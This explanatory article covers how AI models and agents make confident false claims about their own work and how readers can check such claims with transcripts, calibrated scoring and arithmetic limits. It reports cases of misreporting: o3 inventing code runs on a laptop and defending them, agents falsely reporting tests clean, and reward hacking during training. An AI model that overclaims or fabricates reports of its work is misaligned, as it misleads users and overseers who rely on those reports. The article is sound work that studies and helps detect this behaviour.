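# Confident false claims in AI output, and how to detect fabricated capability claims

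## What a fabricated capability claim is

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do or has done, such as a speed, a test score, a finished task or a certification. It is fabricated if it isn't based on any measurement, action or source. Language models, the programs that produce the text in chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, are now given whole tasks, such as repairing a program or reviewing a folder of contracts. The model then writes an account of what it did and how well it went, and some of these accounts describe tests that never ran or approvals that nobody gave.

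The following line is a constructed example. It comes from no real report.

> All 12 modules certified safe in 40 nanoseconds.

A module is a self-contained part of a program, and a nanosecond is a billionth of a second. The line is persuasive partly because it gives an exact count and an exact time, which readers associate with instruments. "Certified" is a technical verb that brings an inspector to mind, and there is no hedge such as "probably" or "as far as the tests go". Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone may make false AI output credible, though the idea still needs empirical testing. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, make the related point that a wrong answer in a confident voice gives the reader no cue to check it.

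The line's omissions are harder to notice. It doesn't identify the modules, define "safe", or name the standard that applied. It gives a time in nanoseconds but no machine, and the time means little without one. It names no inspector, although in standards practice a certification is a third party's statement. It also provides no log or certificate to open.

Precise detail alone doesn't show whether a claim is fabricated, because genuine records look much the same. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between software developers and AI systems that write code. In one of them, a code-checking tool printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." This was genuine output from a tool that had processed real files. The AI system then reported "All clean", but the output showed only that a check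 had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

### Models, agents and transcripts

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly making this prediction and adding a little text. On its own, it can only write. If someone asks it whether a test passes, it can answer "the test passes" even when no test exists.

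An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug. The model writes a request to open a file, and software called a harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model might then write a request to change a line and another to run the tests, and the harness carries out each one and returns the result. Each request, together with its result, is a tool call. When the work ends, the model writes a final message, which is the report the developer sees. The transcript is the full record of the run, with every message and tool call in order.

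The tool results normally come from programs that ran. The report comes from the model, and it can depart from those results.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A traveller could read the message or look in the transcript for a booking request and the reply to it, but only querying the database would settle whether the reservation exists.

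### Hallucinations, fabricated claims and overclaims

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces, whatever the cause. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. Researchers use the word loosely. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would restrict the term to confident errors, which would exclude a wrong answer beginning "I'm not sure, but maybe". Other researchers prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive.

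Whether a claim is fabricated depends on where it came from, so a fabricated claim can happen to be true. If an agent writes that all tests pass without having run them, the claim is fabricated even if the tests would have passed. A claim can also be false without being fabricated, because the agent did real work but made a mistake. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent created four new files and reported that the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14. The directory held ten files, which the agent had miscounted.

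*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Its standard example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. The quality of the work is irrelevant. An agent that reads 30 of 40 files and finds every fault still overclaims if it writes that it read all 40. It does not overclaim if it admits to reading only 30. If the report doesn't mention the gap, the paper counts this separately as an omission but also treats it as misleading.

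These terms differ mainly in what the statement is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that anyone who tests for hallucination should first state the reference "world", such as a body of facts or a single source document. The choice can change the verdict, because a summary that repeats an error in its source is accurate about the document but wrong about the facts. For an overclaim, the reference is the transcript.

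### False, unsupported and impossible claims

A claim is false when applicable evidence contradicts it, as the directory listing contradicted the count of 14 to-do items. It is unsupported when the evidence is not enough to establish it, as with "All clean". It is impossible when arithmetic or physics rules it out, whatever the records contain. A hypothetical example is a score of 87% on a test of ten equally weighted questions, each marked right or wrong, because only multiples of 10% can occur. The nanosecond line may also be impossible, since light travels only about twelve metres in 40 nanoseconds, but that depends on how much work "certified" refers to.

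An unsupported claim may still be true, but unsupported and false claims are easy to confuse in practice. Yang and colleagues write that "a support gap does not by itself establish factual falsity". *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, similarly distinguishes statements that established knowledge refutes from statements that nobody can verify. A reader who finds an unsupported claim has reason to ask for evidence, but not yet to call it false.

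The evidence needed to check an agent's claim is sometimes missing. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that the agent had admitted or corrected after users challenged them. For 56 of these, the surviving records did not show what state the work had been in. An agent's apology cannot replace the missing record, because it is more text from the same model.

In a separate sample of 435 work reports, the same researchers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The sample came from developers who had opted into logging their sessions in public repositories, so the rate may well differ inside companies. But it is high enough that checking only suspicious-looking reports would be a poor policy.

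None of these definitions requires proof of intent. Each compares a statement with something that another person can inspect: a directory, a transcript, or a law of arithmetic. By contrast, the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others "in pursuit of some goal", and a single false report is weak evidence of a goal. In everyday English, "fabricated" implies that someone knowingly made something up, but applied to a model's output it means only that the claim has no basis. Intent still matters to a developer trying to fix the behaviour, who has to know what causes it. It also matters because a system that aimed to mislead might interfere with its own records. But someone deciding whether to release twelve software modules can find out whether anyone checked them without first establishing the model's intent.

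### Four kinds of capability claim

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted users' complaints about agents into 23 types. Four of the types are misstatements, grouped by subject: actions taken, the state of files and systems, the tools an agent has, and the sources it cites. Sorting claims by what could refute them is more useful to someone checking a doubtful report, and it gives four slightly different kinds.

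A reader can refute a performance figure, such as a speed, score or error rate, by checking it against known limits or by measuring again. Such figures can be wrong in papers written by AI research agents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in those papers, cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

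"I ran the tests" and "I updated every file" are claims about work, and the transcript can show that they are false. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. A transcript can't always confirm a claim, however. It can show that the agent edited the file, but not whether the edit solved the problem.

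Calling software "certified", "approved" or "compliant" often means claiming that some body has granted it that status. Only that body or its public register can confirm the claim. Rerunning the software can't, because a program can work perfectly without a certificate. The nearest complaint in the Reddit posts is that an agent misrepresented a source it cited. This accounted for 52 of 6,623 reported failures, compared with 679 for misreported actions. These counts are a poor guide to real frequency, because Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no relation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had encountered it. The failures that those users rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

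Finally, models make statements about their own abilities, which a trial can test. They may claim abilities they lack or deny abilities they have. One user complained that an agent had written "I can't email anyone" while it had a working connection to Gmail. Asking the agent to send the user a test email would have exposed the mistake in a minute. One success proves that the system can do the task under those conditions, but one failure may be due to a badly worded request.

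A single sentence can contain several kinds of claim. In the constructed line, "40 nanoseconds" is a performance figure, "all 12 modules" describes work, and "certified" is a claim about standing. Each part needs its own check, because the time could be false even if the certificate is real. The checks below follow the order of the four kinds, except that reading the transcript comes first because it usually takes less work than repeating a measurement.

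### Five questions for any claim

A claim can be checked only if it is specific enough to fail. Answering five questions usually makes it that specific: what did the system do, to what, how much of it, under what conditions, and where is the evidence?

Another of Yang and colleagues' cases illustrates the questions. An agent rebuilt a plugin, or add-on, for a program called OpenCode. The plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung. The test was real, but it used a mock client in place of the real program. The table compares the constructed line with what the record of the plugin test supported.

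| Question | "All 12 modules certified safe in 40 nanoseconds" | The plugin test |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | "Certified", with no named procedure | Ran a start-up test |
| To what? | Modules without names | The rebuilt plugin, by itself |
| How much? | "All 12", with no list to count against | One start-up, in 19 milliseconds |
| Under what conditions? | No machine and no standard | With a stand-in for the real program |
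| Where is the evidence? | Nowhere | In the recorded test result |

Once the fourth answer is included, "should start normally" means only that the plugin starts in isolation and that nobody has yet tried it in OpenCode. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents write their reports this way from the start, giving the version, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. They add that nobody has yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

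A reader can also ask the agent the five questions. The first four answers will be new claims from the model. The fifth is more useful than those if it points to something outside the report that a person can check, such as a log file or a certificate number.

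## Why models make confident claims that are false

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can contribute to confident false claims. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also compare versions of the model on standard tests, called benchmarks, and tend to keep the versions that score well.

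In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The three different dates suggest that the model was guessing, but someone who saw only one of them couldn't have told.

### Pretraining and facts without a pattern

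Some false statements come from errors in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a model towards errors even if every sentence it learns from is true.

Their proof connects two tasks: generating valid text, and judging whether a finished piece of text is valid. Generating is at least as hard as judging, because anyone who has a language model can use it as a judge. They look up how probable the model finds a text, and call the text valid if the probability is high enough. If this judge makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors. The exact statement needs a few symbols:

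- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- p is the training distribution, which gives the probability of each text in the training data. It gives errors a probability of zero.
- p̂ is the model, which assigns its own probability to each text.
- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.
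- err_iiv is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the judge's test consists of valid texts drawn from p, and the other half of errors picked at random from E. The judge accepts a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ is a mismatch between the model and the training data. Take all the texts that the judge accepts, and add up their probabilities under p̂ and then under p. δ is the difference between the two totals.

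For any model and any error-free training distribution,

> err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

For example, suppose that the only possible texts are 365 statements, each giving a different birthday for the same person, and that the model has no information about the date. It gives each statement a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them. It is right to reject the 364 false statements but wrong to reject the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so both totals are zero and δ is zero too. The inequality then gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

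The proof handles the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a false text, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|E|. The same text has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the judge's test, so the model produces such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test. If the judge rejects a true text, the model must have given it very little probability. When δ is small, the model gives the rejected texts about the same total probability as the training data does. The true texts among them can account for only a small part of that total, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

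The inequality gives a useful bound only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the accepted texts too much total probability, scaling all of those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its fit to the training data, so successful training should remove the mismatch. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies. Calibration also matters when a model states its own confidence.

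Most facts in a large body of text are rare. To study these, Kalai and colleagues consider questions that have one right answer and give no hint of it, such as a person's birthday. They define the singleton rate as the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples. The idea builds on Alan Turing's estimate that if a fifth of the items in a sample have appeared only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about a fifth. A pretrained model can only guess the answer to a new question, and a guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

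That figure leaves out some corrections. The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

> err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million. The simple version is therefore a fair summary only when the training set is very large.

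The result fits what users see. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats these facts many times. They are more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in one obituary. Invented book and article references fit less well, since the details of a publication usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a model that represents the subject badly. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", for example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks, such as "EEP", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but they still can't work out a birthday that was missing from their training text.

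Training text also doesn't contain the result of a test run this afternoon or the number of a certificate issued last week. An agent can find these out by running the test or opening the register, but it can also skip that step and still report that all tests pass. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that people ask the model the same kinds of questions that appear in its training. But an agent that hasn't checked lacks the information it needs, just as the model in the theorem does.

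None of this makes hallucination inevitable. The theorem applies to base models, which are models straight from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering the questions it covers and saying "I don't know" to everything else. It would have a large δ because it would not match the frequencies in the training text, but an assistant doesn't need to match them. OpenAI's post for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text isn't enough, since the proof already allows for them. Post-training has to teach the model when to abstain.

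### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training reduces hallucinations, and according to Kalai and colleagues, it would reduce them further if the usual scoring did not reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and even a 1% chance gives a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

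A later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, shows this effect in real scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. It had scored lower the first time because it abstained so often.

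They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)·t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) The table shows the expected score from answering. A negative number means that the model would do better to abstain.

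| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some entrance exams in India use them. Telling the model the penalty is newer. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses can each be best under some penalty, so developers have no agreed target. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every setting by guessing when wrong answers lose no points and answering more cautiously when they lose many.

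Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalizing wrong answers changes which model looks better. They ran four leading models with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

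This experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad. It doesn't show how many of today's hallucinations come from scoring, because nobody has trained the same model at full scale under each scheme and compared the results. The argument about incentives depends on how closely developers follow benchmark scores when they choose data and methods. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, so they were probably well placed to know this. However, their account also moves some of the blame from the companies that build models to the people who write tests.

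The same incentive affects agents. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks, checks whether a proposed repair passes a set of tests. An agent that submits a broken repair gets the same score as one that says it could not find a solution. Access to a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search turns up nothing useful.

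Few benchmarks have adopted the remedy. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6. It is unclear whether any of the ten has since changed its main score.

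Parts of the idea have appeared elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and performance document published with the model, uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate alongside accuracy in its AA-Omniscience test. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, the model was wrong on about 37% of the whole test.

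*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering. An error loses 4 points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The products are not told about the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how they behave as sold. This is reasonable, since few users state a confidence threshold, but it omits the part of the remedy that Kalai and colleagues consider most important, which is telling the model the penalty.

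Other researchers use penalties to change a model's behaviour. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs for errors and abstentions in the prompt, along with short reminders about truthfulness and humility. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) builds the threshold into training and reports good calibration with little loss of general ability. Both deal with questions that have a known answer. An agent's report on its own work is harder to score because someone first has to establish what the agent did.

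### Reinforcement learning that rewards apparent success

In reinforcement learning, a model's reward depends on the grader's judgment, even when that judgment is wrong. The grader may be a program that checks a result, or another language model that reads the answer. If it can't distinguish a finished task from a convincing false claim, both earn the same reward. Suppose a model cannot do a task, and the grader mistakenly accepts one in ten false claims of success. If an accepted claim earns one point, claiming success earns 0.1 points on average and admitting failure earns nothing, the same arithmetic as in the exam. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

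The best-known case involves o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and use tools such as web browsing and Python while they reason. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a version of o3 before its release. Its staff and automated investigators held more than 1,000 conversations with the model, then used software to search the transcripts for unusual behaviour.

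The version that Transluce tested had no tool for running code. Its output often included false claims that it had run code, and when users challenged these claims, it generated detailed defenses of them. In 71 transcripts, the claim was that it had run code on its own laptop. Some of these claims included an account of working "outside of ChatGPT" and copying the numbers into the answer. Transluce counted 352 detailed false justifications and found similar claims in the output of two related OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini.

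These counts are weak evidence of how often o3 did this in ordinary use, because the investigators were looking for the behaviour and tested the model without tools it had when OpenAI released it. The transcripts do show that such claims can grow beyond a single false statement. When users asked for more detail, the model gave more false detail, including a machine, a procedure and a reason for any discrepancy.

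OpenAI later explained that its graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. As a remedy, it trained models on tasks it knew to be infeasible and rewarded them for admitting that they could not finish. Any claim of success on such a task must be false, so the grader no longer has to judge how convincing the report is. But developers can do this only for tasks they already know to be infeasible. They have to hope that the honesty carries over to ordinary work, where a task may turn out to be impossible halfway through without the grader being told. Smyth and colleagues' measurements of overclaiming in newer models, described below, partly test whether it does.

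### Deception, improvisation or a wrongly learned goal

The laptop claims started an argument about what o3 was doing. The table sets out four readings and the evidence that would favour each.

| Reading | Where the false claim comes from | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The model has information that the claim is false and makes it anyway, to gain something | It gives the true answer when nothing is at stake, and makes more false claims when they pay |
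| Improvisation | The model continues the part of a human worker and fills in the details | It makes claims that gain nothing, and stops when the prompt reminds it that it is a program |
| Specification gaming | Graders rewarded the appearance of success | The claims grow during reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that the grader can't check |
| A wrongly learned goal | Training instilled an aim such as seeming successful, which usually went along with real success | The claims continue in new settings where they no longer earn any reward |

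More than one of these explanations can be true. Specification gaming describes how training produced the behaviour, while the other three describe what the model does now. For example, careless grading could have taught a model to improvise or to deceive.

The best evidence for improvisation comes from false claims that gain the model nothing. Users caught o3 claiming an afternoon or a weekend of work, in one case after 36 seconds. A person given the same task might truthfully say the same thing, and pretraining consists largely of imitating text that people wrote. The laptop claim is harder to explain this way, because a calculation on a real computer makes a number more believable, which would give a model trying to win the user over some reason to invent one. But a human programmer would also have a laptop, so even this case doesn't rule out improvisation.

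The same uncertainty applies to other models. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of Claude agents given the task of reducing global poverty. One of them built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the agents began to promote it by email. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained what AI Digest describes as factual errors, "hallucinations, or possibly lies". The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The made-up addresses are evidence against simple deception, since an email that reaches no one can't persuade anyone, but they don't explain how the agents came to write the claims in the emails. The agents may also have picked up some of these claims from one another, a problem that comes up again with cited sources.

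Researchers can't separate a lie from a mistake without knowing how the model would answer if it had no reason to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Many leading models stated falsehoods when pressured to, so missing knowledge can't explain every false statement. Researchers could test o3 in a similar way by asking it, in a fresh conversation with nothing at stake, whether it can run code on its own computer. If it answered no there but yes when a user challenged its answer, ignorance would be a poor explanation. If it answered yes both times, it may have been mistaken about its abilities.

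That comparison would still not distinguish deception from improvisation, because an actor can also know the truth while playing a part. To tell them apart, researchers could separately vary the benefit of being believed and whether the prompt reminds the model that it is a program without a laptop. Changing the benefit should affect deception more than improvisation, while the reminder should have the opposite pattern. The reminder would need careful wording, because it could also signal to a deceptive model that it is about to be caught.

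On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes experiments with models that generate statements they believe to be false. The best methods for making the models more honest were further training on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. If asking for honesty removes a false claim, the model probably already had the relevant information. If the claim remains, the result is less informative, because the model may be mistaken or the request may have been too weak.

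The best evidence on specification gaming would come from comparing copies of a model saved at different points in training. Researchers could give each copy the same impossible tasks and count its false reports. If the copy from before reinforcement learning already claimed to own a laptop, imitation of human text would be a large part of the cause. If the claims appeared only later, and a second copy trained with stricter graders made fewer of them, the rewards would be the more likely cause. Researchers could then test for a wrongly learned goal by checking whether the model still exaggerated its work in casual conversation, where no one is grading a task. Outsiders usually can't run these tests because developers seldom release copies from partway through training.

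OpenAI's account of its graders makes specification gaming the best-supported explanation of how o3's behaviour arose, although that account comes from the company that trained the model. Transluce found the same behaviour in o1 and o3-mini, which fits this explanation because OpenAI trained those models with reinforcement learning too. But the three models may also have learned from much the same text, which would fit improvisation equally well. The transcripts alone can't show whether o3 had the truth available when it claimed to have a laptop.

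## Testing a claim against physical and arithmetic limits

A reader can test a claim without knowing why a model made it. The easiest test uses only the claim, a few published figures and some arithmetic, so it requires no access to the system. The reader calculates the least time, data or energy the claimed work would require and compares it with the reported figure. Sometimes a clock is enough to disprove a claim, as when o3 claimed to have spent hours on a task 36 seconds after receiving it.

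The estimate should favour the claim by assuming the least work that fits the wording and, if the report names no machine, the fastest one that exists. A claim that fails even under these assumptions is impossible, but one that only beats a typical time may be the result of good engineering.

### The nanosecond claim

The constructed example was "All 12 modules certified safe in 40 nanoseconds." In 40 nanoseconds, light travels about 12 metres and a 3 GHz processor completes 120 clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. A single core checking the modules one at a time would have ten cycles for each, enough for a few dozen simple instructions such as adding two numbers. Twelve cores working in parallel would have 120 cycles per module, still enough for only a few hundred instructions.

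In 40 nanoseconds, a signal travelling at the speed of light can go at most six metres and back, so no server in another building could have answered a request. If "certified" means that a distant certification body gave its approval during that time, distance alone makes the claim impossible.

Suppose instead that a program on the same machine inspected the modules. It would at least have to read all 12, which come to 480,000 bytes if each has 1,000 lines of 40 characters. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory bandwidth of the B200, an NVIDIA chip for AI work, as 8 terabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, so the B200 can read 8,000 bytes per nanosecond. At that rate, reading the modules takes 60 nanoseconds, not counting any time to check them. The smaller, faster memory inside the chip could supply the text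 sooner, but only if the text had already been loaded there.

The table compares 40 nanoseconds with the times for other tasks that "certified" might involve. The memory fetch and signature check times are rough figures for ordinary processors.

| Job | Time | Multiple of 40 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching one item from main memory | About 100 nanoseconds | 2.5 |
| Checking one digital signature | Tens of microseconds | Roughly 1,000 |
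| Writing one token with a 49 GB language model | About 6 milliseconds | About 150,000 |
| Time allowed per problem in a test of software verifiers | 900 seconds | 22.5 billion |

A digital signature is a code that lets a computer confirm who issued a file. Checking one is about the least work a program could do to confirm an existing certificate, and even that takes far too long.

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one, it normally has to read its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 24.5 billion weights of two bytes each has to read 49 GB, which takes about 6.1 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. Splitting the model across eight B200 chips would cut this to just under 0.8 milliseconds, still about 19,000 times the claimed time. Some models use only part of their weights for each token and so have less to read, but no model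 of this size could have written even one word of a verdict in the time claimed.

The last row concerns formal proof, the strictest meaning "certified safe" could have. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers, programs that try to prove code obeys a stated rule for every possible input. The verifiers were general-purpose tools, but all 912 test problems came from neural-network code. The researchers knew the right answers in advance and allowed 900 seconds of processor time per problem. On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

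Almost all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, while correct ones came throughout the 900 seconds. A very quick verdict therefore deserves more suspicion than a slow one. Even four seconds is 100 million times as long as 40 nanoseconds. These run times give a sense of scale but don't set a lower limit, because a proof about a very short program could finish much sooner. The constructed line fails because of the limits on distance and reading.

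### When a nanosecond figure is right

Some reports of nanosecond times are accurate, because a processor can fetch a stored answer from its fastest memory in about a nanosecond. If a program had checked the modules the day before and kept the verdicts in that memory, it could look up all 12 within 40 nanoseconds. A claim that it certified the modules in that time would still be false, because the time covers only the lookup.

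Dedicated circuits can also test simple conditions this quickly. Many servers store a few extra bits with each value in memory, and a circuit uses them to detect corruption within nanoseconds. The circuit can check only the condition its designers built into it, which is much narrower than "safe".

Nanosecond figures may also come from confusing latency, the time one item takes, with throughput, the number of items finished per second. Suppose 10,000 processing units each take 10 microseconds to check one item. Together they finish 10,000 items every 10 microseconds, an average of one per nanosecond. That is a fair description of the throughput, but saying that each item takes a nanosecond understates the latency by a factor of 10,000.

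A simple formula connects the two:

> items in progress = throughput × latency

Dividing the time one operation takes by the claimed interval between operations shows how much equipment a claim implies. If one signature check takes 40 microseconds and a report claims a check every 40 nanoseconds, then 1,000 checks must be in progress at any moment. That is plausible in a data centre but not on a laptop. Running checks in parallel can't explain the constructed line, which has only 12 modules and gives 40 nanoseconds as the total time.

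Timing mistakes can also produce impossible figures. Programs often hand work to a graphics processor, or GPU, and continue without waiting for it to finish. If the timer stops at that point, it may record a few microseconds for a job that takes seconds. Using the wrong unit can cause an even larger error, since 40 milliseconds written as 40 nanoseconds is wrong by a factor of a million.

An impossible number proves that something is wrong with a claim, but not that a model made it up. For example, Manino and colleagues write that a verifier called CBMC gave 492 definite verdicts and 440 inconclusive ones. A reader can add these in a few seconds and see that they total 932, although there were only 912 problems. The paper's results table lists 420 inconclusive verdicts, which makes the total right, so the 440 is evidently a slip.

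### A lower bound on time

For a computing task, a general formula gives the shortest possible time:

> T ≥ max(operations / peak rate, bytes moved / bandwidth)

T is the time the task takes. "Operations" is the number of arithmetic steps, and the peak rate is the most steps the hardware can perform per second. "Bytes moved" is the amount of data that has to pass between the chip and its memory. A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the formula uses the larger of the calculation time and the data-movement time instead of adding them.

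Suppose a program adds two lists of a billion numbers, pair by pair, and stores the sums in a third list. Each number has 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so the program reads 8 GB and writes 4 GB, moving 12 GB in total. NVIDIA's H100, the generation before the B200, has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so moving the data takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The billion additions would take only about 0.015 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of roughly 67 trillion per second, so memory bandwidth sets the limit. A reported time of 1 millisecond would imply a bandwidth of 12 terabytes per second, more than three times what the chip has. Better code can't bring the time below 3.6 milliseconds as long as the lists start and end in the chip's main memory.

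In other tasks the arithmetic sets the limit. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) work through an example in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 grids of numbers. Every number in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and almost as many additions, which makes about 137 billion operations in all. The data come to only 201 million bytes, which an H100 can move in 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.28 milliseconds at the chip's published peak of about 495 trillion operations per second for the number format they first assume. This is longer than moving the data takes, so the arithmetic sets the minimum runtime.

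The bound depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, the H100's peak rate doubles and the bound falls to 0.14 milliseconds. When a program's format is unknown, the lower figure is the safer one to use, because a time of 0.2 milliseconds is ordinary with 16-bit numbers but impossible in the slower format.

A lower bound also limits how much faster a program can become. If the program that adds the two lists now takes 9 milliseconds on an H100, even a perfect rewrite could be only 2.5 times faster on the same chip. A claimed tenfold speedup must involve different hardware, a different task or a mistake.

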